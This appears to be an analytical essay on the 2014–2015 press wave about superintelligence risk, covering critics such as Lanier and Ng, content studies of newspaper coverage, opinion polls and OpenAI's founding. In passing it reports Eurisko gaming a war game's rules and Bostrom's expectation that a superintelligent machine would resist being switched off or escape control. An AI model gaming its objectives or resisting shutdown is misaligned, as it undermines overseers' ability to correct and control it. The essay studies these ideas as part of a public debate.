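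Khatchadourian found a small, harmless example in Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it fielded thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and beat its human opponents in a national tournament. The opponents insisted on a rule change, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. It had no will of its own, yet it found strategies that the other players thought were outside the spirit of the game.

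Etzioni's distinction suggests a solution, which is to build only tools that answer questions. Bostrom had considered this and was not sure it would be safer. He suggested, but did not demonstrate, that a machine may have to plan and run experiments to answer a hard question, so there might be "agent-like processes within it". Companies may also want more than such tools. An engineer who hands a coding task to an AI model wants it to choose the steps itself, which already gives it some of the autonomy that Etzioni thought intelligent software lacked.

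### Lanier's comparison with religion

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer who worked at Microsoft, thought the whole debate was misconceived. His talk *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on the website Edge, was a response to news reports about Hawking and Musk. He admired many of the algorithms but objected to the story that they were leading to a new form of life, which he said added "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field. In his account, believers expect an end of days, after which an all-powerful being will run the world, and they stand in awe of it.

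Lanier's main concern was who gains from this belief. A translation program works only because its makers collect examples from millions of translators every day without paying them. People who take the program for an independent intelligence overlook those translators. He compared this to a priesthood that has people build pyramids for a god while an elite benefits.

Lanier also proposed a thought experiment about cheap, 3-D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI controlled them. Society would have to find a way to stop the drones in any case, and talk of AI distracted from that. This argument works for a program no more capable than the teenagers, but not for one that can foresee and defeat every attempt to stop it, the case that worried Bostrom. Lanier answered that no existing algorithm was good enough to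 run the drones, which repeats the "too early" objection.

Khatchadourian gave Lanier's comparison some support. Bostrom came out of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome death through technology, and wore an ankle band with the contact details of a company that would freeze his body. A friend from his student days traced his interest in science to a wish to live forever. This background may explain why the idea appealed to him and others like him, but an idea can appeal for religious reasons and still be true. Russell said that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved the problems Bostrom described "are not real".

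### Distraction from present harms

Ng also objected that talk of superintelligence was "a distraction from the conversation about…serious issues", as McMillan (2015) quoted him in the Wired article *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*. He was thinking mainly of jobs. The share of Americans working on farms took about 200 years to fall from 90 percent to about 2 percent, and Ng expected AI to bring change much faster. The country had three million truck drivers, and retraining workers had always been hard for its education system. McMillan added that the people Wired had interviewed from the Puerto Rico meeting saw both short-term and long-term issues, but "it's the long-term questions getting all the press".

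Others have made the same complaint since. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates such risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim with three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Half of the second group were in Britain, and everyone else was in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes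 were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms. In the second, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms lower, as Ng would have predicted, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

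This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about jobs. But Ng and McMillan were talking about public discussion and press coverage. An editor who runs a story about Hawking may have no room for one about truck drivers, and a survey of readers cannot detect that. The experiments also did not measure research money or politicians' time. Hoes put the result more carefully than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Bostrom had the opposite worry. When AI researchers began to take up privacy, unemployment and weapons, he told Khatchadourian he feared that these subjects would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

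Yoshua Bengio thought the warnings could do direct harm. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, he complained of "fear-mongering" that might drive away students and investors. He also feared that "crazy people out there who believe these claims of extreme danger to humanity" might attack researchers. Bengio later issued such warnings himself. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2024 article of his in Science as an example of the view that AI could escape human control. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* quotes the same warning, which Hinton also signed: "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". Bengio's change of mind means that the AI researchers of 2015 are no longer united against the warnings, though it does not prove the warnings right.

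### Whom the longer articles treated as experts

Newspapers and magazines also ran columns and articles long enough to cover both the warnings and the objections. Most of the writers could not judge the technical questions themselves, so their judgment of the dispute depended a lot on whom they asked.

Some columnists gave their own verdict. Nick Bilton opened a New York Times column in November 2014 by saying that AI scared him more than Ebola, bird flu or SARS, since people could stop those with enough resources, while AI "could soon become unstoppable". The column, reprinted with a translation in Kekenet's *人工智能与核武器 哪个更危险* (2014), used Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, to explain what AI was. Bilton's "soon" went well beyond Bostrom, who made no claim about dates. In August, Timothy B. Lee had taken the other side in Vox with five reasons not to worry. The first was that genuine intelligence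 takes more than raw computing power. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarized Lee's piece and called Bostrom one of "some AI experts". He was a philosopher, so this made the dispute look more like one among AI researchers than it was.

The Economist's briefing of May 2015, *Rise of the machines*, ran under a line saying that AI scared people "excessively so". It drew on people who had built AI systems, including Ng, Chris Bishop of Microsoft and the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks. Musk, Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees represented the worried side, but Russell did not appear. The briefing gave the price Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind, but omitted that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. A reader would have concluded that hardly any insiders were concerned. The writers conceded to the "doom-mongers" that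 the brain is a machine, so building something equivalent must be possible in principle. They then argued that current programs had no goals or motivations, and advised readers to worry about their jobs first.

The magazine's editorial in the same issue, *Powerful computers will reshape humanity's future*, was less dismissive. It said that planning even for distant "full" AI was prudent, and that the question was "how to worry wisely". The editors thought planning would be easier than it seemed, because societies already control bureaucracies, markets and armies, which have superhuman capacities and interests of their own. They proposed openness to scrutiny and an off-switch. A blog post, *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, called the comparison outlandish. The comparison is useful for thinking about oversight, but armies and markets consist of people, whom a government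 can persuade, pay or arrest. And Bostrom expected a superintelligent machine to protect itself against being switched off.

Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote about the people who were worried about superintelligence. In August 2015 he went to a conference at Google on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. His article about it was reprinted as NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He was alarmed that a movement once mostly concerned with global poverty was turning to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his explanation that its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members".

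Matthews also attacked a calculation he kept hearing. Bostrom had estimated that 10^52 people might live in the future if humanity spreads through space and learns to run minds on computers. If this figure has even a 1 percent chance of being right, and a donation cuts the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percent, the expected gain is still 10^30 lives, far more than any poverty programme could save. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes Matthews's objection that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything".

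Matthews was right about that calculation. But the case for working on AI does not depend on it if the chance of disaster is near the 15 percent that many of Bostrom's respondents gave. Members of the movement replied within days. *Effective altruism is a big tent* called the article well worth reading, while *A response to Matthews on AI risk* disputed his facts and background research.

More than the other journalists, Khatchadourian presented AI researchers as experts who disagreed with one another. Besides Etzioni, Russell and Hinton, he quoted Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who thought AI was "eons away", and Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who saw a 25 percent chance of it by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it would never come. David McAllester, who had led the long-term group at the AAAI panel of 2008–09, told him it would be "hubris" to claim 99 percent certainty that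 people were safe for fifty years. The profile showed that the field had no agreed timetable, a more accurate account than Bilton's "soon" or The Economist's portrayal of insiders as calm.

Joel Achenbach's "The AI Anxiety", the Washington Post's long article of December 2015, relied more on researchers at MIT. In the abridged version in The Week, Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said the subject "rarely comes up" there and noted that self-driving cars still had trouble with rain and snow. Her colleague Boris Katz worried about "superstupid" machines that people gave too much power under rules nobody had fully thought through. Achenbach's example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes. He accepted the view of most AI researchers that Bostrom's fears were premature, and wrote that the rise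 of those fears to prominence was "as much a story about media relations" as about technology.

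## How much the coverage grew and what can be traced to it

Articles warning of superintelligence were easy to find in 2014 and 2015, but that does not show what share of AI coverage they made up or whether they changed what anybody thought or did. Researchers have since counted and classified newspaper articles about AI, and pollsters began asking the public about the danger in the same month as Hawking's BBC interview.

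### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz collected every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million in all. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", of which there were a little over 8,000.

Fast and Horvitz then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 15 cents for each paragraph they rated. Three raters scored each paragraph on two five-point scales, one for how closely it concerned AI and one for how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed from a list. One of the concerns was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, and the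 2015 film *Ex Machina*. The researchers dropped paragraphs that the raters found irrelevant and grouped the rest by article and year. They then calculated what share of the newspaper's articles discussed AI, and what share of those articles raised each hope or concern.

The three raters often disagreed about the concerns, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many votes a concern needed to count. They tested this on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one rater had marked for it. The concern was present in 81 percent of them. Requiring two votes would have removed all the false cases, but also 41 percent of the true ones. They settled on one vote because many of the concerns were rare. About a fifth of the paragraphs counted under a concern may therefore not belong there, and nobody measured the error for loss of control.

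The share of articles that discussed AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Among articles about AI, the share that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s, and worry about jobs also rose sharply.

Judging by these results, a regular reader of the Times in 2015 probably met AI mostly in hopeful articles about products and research rather than in warnings of doom. Fast and Horvitz also identified the newspaper's subject keywords most closely associated with AI in each period. For 2010 to 2015 these included "doomsday", but also "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "e-learning". Warnings made up a growing share of AI coverage, which was itself growing fast and had started to grow more than four years before Hawking's op-ed.

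The study is much less informative about the wave itself. The raters found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few dozen articles could change the trend substantially. The figures are yearly, so they don't distinguish the week after Hawking's interview from the rest of 2014. The ratio of optimistic to pessimistic articles covers all thirty years and counts a front-page warning the same as a short item about a gadget. A paragraph about a film could also count as a mention of loss of control.

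To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the rated paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Mentions of loss of control followed a similar trend to those in the Times. In a sample of 100 posts, the program had a precision of 0.8. This supports the Times finding, but Reddit was not independent of the press. Its users share and discuss news articles, and both Gates and Hawking answered questions about AI on the site in 2015.

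Horvitz had also taken part in the events he was studying. He had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting and, with Selman, had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09. He and Fast called the cause of the 2009 rise "unclear", but noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page article about the panel. Paid strangers did the rating, which limits how much his views could affect the result, though he and Fast chose the list of concerns.

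### Later counts

Other researchers put the steepest growth later. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five American dailies from 2009 to September 2018 and read a sample of 399 articles, drawn in proportion to each year's total. The sample contained 10 articles from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 142 from 2018. Coverage of AI thus more than doubled in 2015, the year of the open letter, and grew even faster in 2016, after the wave had ended. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed the earlier studies and dated the start of the big increase to around 2014 to 2016.

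This is compatible with Fast and Horvitz's date of 2009. Their data stop in mid-2016, so growth from a very low level fills most of their chart, but the same years would look like a gentle slope on a chart that runs to 2018.

Business was the most common main topic in the articles that Chuan and colleagues read. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or about 9 percent, and the share of articles that discussed threats at all was highest in 2018, not 2015. About 53 percent of the articles mentioned a benefit and 48 percent a risk. Journalists were fairly specific about risks such as job losses and privacy, but vague about threats to human existence. That matches the headlines of 2014, which announced the end of mankind without explaining how it would happen.

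The findings on tone differ. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. The number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018, and the tone became more critical over the decade. But the four risks they searched for were biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and misinformation, so their result is not evidence that fear of superintelligence grew. They also found that articles on governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, with most of the increase after 2017. Most reports of Musk's MIT remarks had left out his suggestion of a regulator, and the subject was still unusual in the press a year later.

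*From Skynet to Siri*, a 2018 University of Delaware thesis, helps to explain how people could remember the coverage as alarming when most of it was not. Most items in its small sample, drawn from three newspapers and a cable news channel, presented AI favourably. But science running out of control, as in *Frankenstein*, was one of the two most common ways of framing the subject, along with social progress.

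### What people told pollsters

In December 2014 the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with Hawking that full AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27 percent answered that it "probably would" and 50 percent that it "probably would not". Among respondents under 30, the group in the headline, 38 percent answered "probably would".

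Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015. It asked how worried they were that intelligent machines might "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. This does not show a rise from YouGov's 27 percent, because the questions differed. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, and the YouGov question also attributed the idea to Hawking.

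In Britain, the British Science Association commissioned a YouGov survey that the press reported in March 2016. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36 percent believed AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity". Sixty percent expected robots and AI to mean fewer jobs within ten years. The sample was more than 2,000 people, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*.

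The American television programme *60 Minutes* and the magazine *Vanity Fair* polled 1,021 adults by telephone from 5 to 9 February 2016. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) reports that 53 percent called the quest to advance AI important, 20 percent unnecessary and 15 percent dangerous, while 4 percent thought it would make God angry. Thirty percent considered artificial intelligence the greater threat to humanity, and about two thirds chose human intelligence. Three percent picked Stephen Hawking's house as a place to hide from a robot army, a question that suggests the poll was not entirely serious.

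All these questions asked people about AI directly. When YouGov instead asked Britons in 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 5 percent included robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). Many people were willing to call AI a threat to humanity when asked about it, but few ranked it among the main threats.

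### Looking for an effect on opinion

To show that the coverage changed opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after it and find a difference between people who had followed the news and people who had not. Even then, advances in AI could explain a change, since readers were also hearing about self-driving cars and voice assistants on phones.

The most direct evidence from the time on whether the press was frightening its readers comes from Monmouth, which asked respondents how much they had read or heard about recent developments in AI. Among those who had heard a lot, 44 percent were worried about the survival of the human race, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little and 47 percent of those who had heard nothing at all. If the press had been frightening its readers, the first group should have been the most worried, so the poll gives no sign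 of an effect. The comparison is imperfect, because hearing about AI is not the same as reading a warning, and people who follow technology may be harder to scare. College graduates, for instance, had heard more and were much less worried.

The pollsters also repeated a question from 1987 about whether AI would do more harm or more good. The share expecting more harm rose only from 39 to 42 percent, but the share expecting more good fell from 20 to 11 percent. Anything in those 28 years could have caused the fall. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that reading headlines about extinction can raise people's estimate of the danger shortly afterward, but they don't show that the headlines of 2014 had a lasting effect.

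### The founding of OpenAI

Decisions by a few people are easier to trace than public opinion, because those people leave letters. Musk explained his gift to FLI by pointing to the researchers' open letter. After that gift, the most important decision to follow the wave was the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced the company with a group of AI researchers on 11 December 2015.

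In the launch statement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described OpenAI as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of everyone. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They did not mention Bostrom, superintelligence or extinction. Musk argued in the online magazine Backchannel that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group could use it to dominate the rest. His argument was about who owns AI, whereas Bostrom's control problem would remain whoever owned it.

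Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how the plan began. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to it. The plan made safety a basic requirement and listed Gates as one of five people who might oversee the project.

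Neither man cited a newspaper article as a reason. Their stated concern was Google, which had bought DeepMind in early 2014. Musk had invested in DeepMind, and has since said that his quarrels with Google's co-founder Larry Page over AI safety pushed him to help start OpenAI. He already had ties to DeepMind and Page, and had voiced his concern on television, before Bostrom's book came out.

There is better evidence that the book influenced Musk and Altman than that the press coverage did. Musk recommended it in August 2014, and Altman praised it in a February 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The book gave them a shared argument, though the emails suggest that rivalry with Google made the matter urgent. Press coverage may have helped Altman find the book or made researchers more willing to join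 OpenAI, but no document shows this. Altman did tell Musk that his public support would help with recruiting, so the founders valued publicity as something they could use.

The emails are an incomplete record because the two sides in a lawsuit chose which ones to put forward, and people do not always write down what first gave them an idea. An email in which a founder or donor named an article as the reason for acting would be good evidence that the press had an influence, as would a researcher's account of joining because of an article. For OpenAI, the surviving evidence points to private contacts as the main influence, followed by the book.

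### "Robot panic" and the coverage since 2023

At the end of 2015, the Guardian judged that "robot panic" had peaked that year. This was a reasonable description of the previous two years but turned out to be wrong as a forecast. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles about AI from 18 popular English-language news sites and found that the average rose from 132 a month to 842 after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

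The later coverage also expressed more alarm about AI. The three researchers took 200 sentences that used the language of danger from the six months before ChatGPT's release and 200 from the six months after. Two people independently judged whether AI was the source of the danger in each sentence. One found that it was in 35 percent of the sentences from before the release and 64 percent of those from after, while the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from mentions of fraud and other specific misuses, but mentions of broad or unexplained threats from AI also roughly doubled.

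Even so, extinction remained a small part of the coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to classify 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 percent mentioned existential risks, while 51 percent mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception. *Disappointment or hype?*, a 2026 study of three leading American dailies, also describes coverage that was cautious in tone and paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures.

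Monmouth University (2023) repeated its 2015 question about extinction and found 55 percent of people worried, up from 44 percent. The poll surveyed 805 people in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, according to AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of such polls. Answers about jobs and quality of life had hardly changed since 2015. By 2023 people could try a capable chatbot themselves and had more news to read, so the poll cannot separate the effect of the coverage from that of the technology.

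Recent British opinion of AI is gloomy, mostly for more ordinary reasons than superintelligence. In May, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reported on a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people. In the survey, 57 percent of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, and 22 percent expected job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41 percent say they are afraid of AI and only 24 percent consider it positive for humanity.
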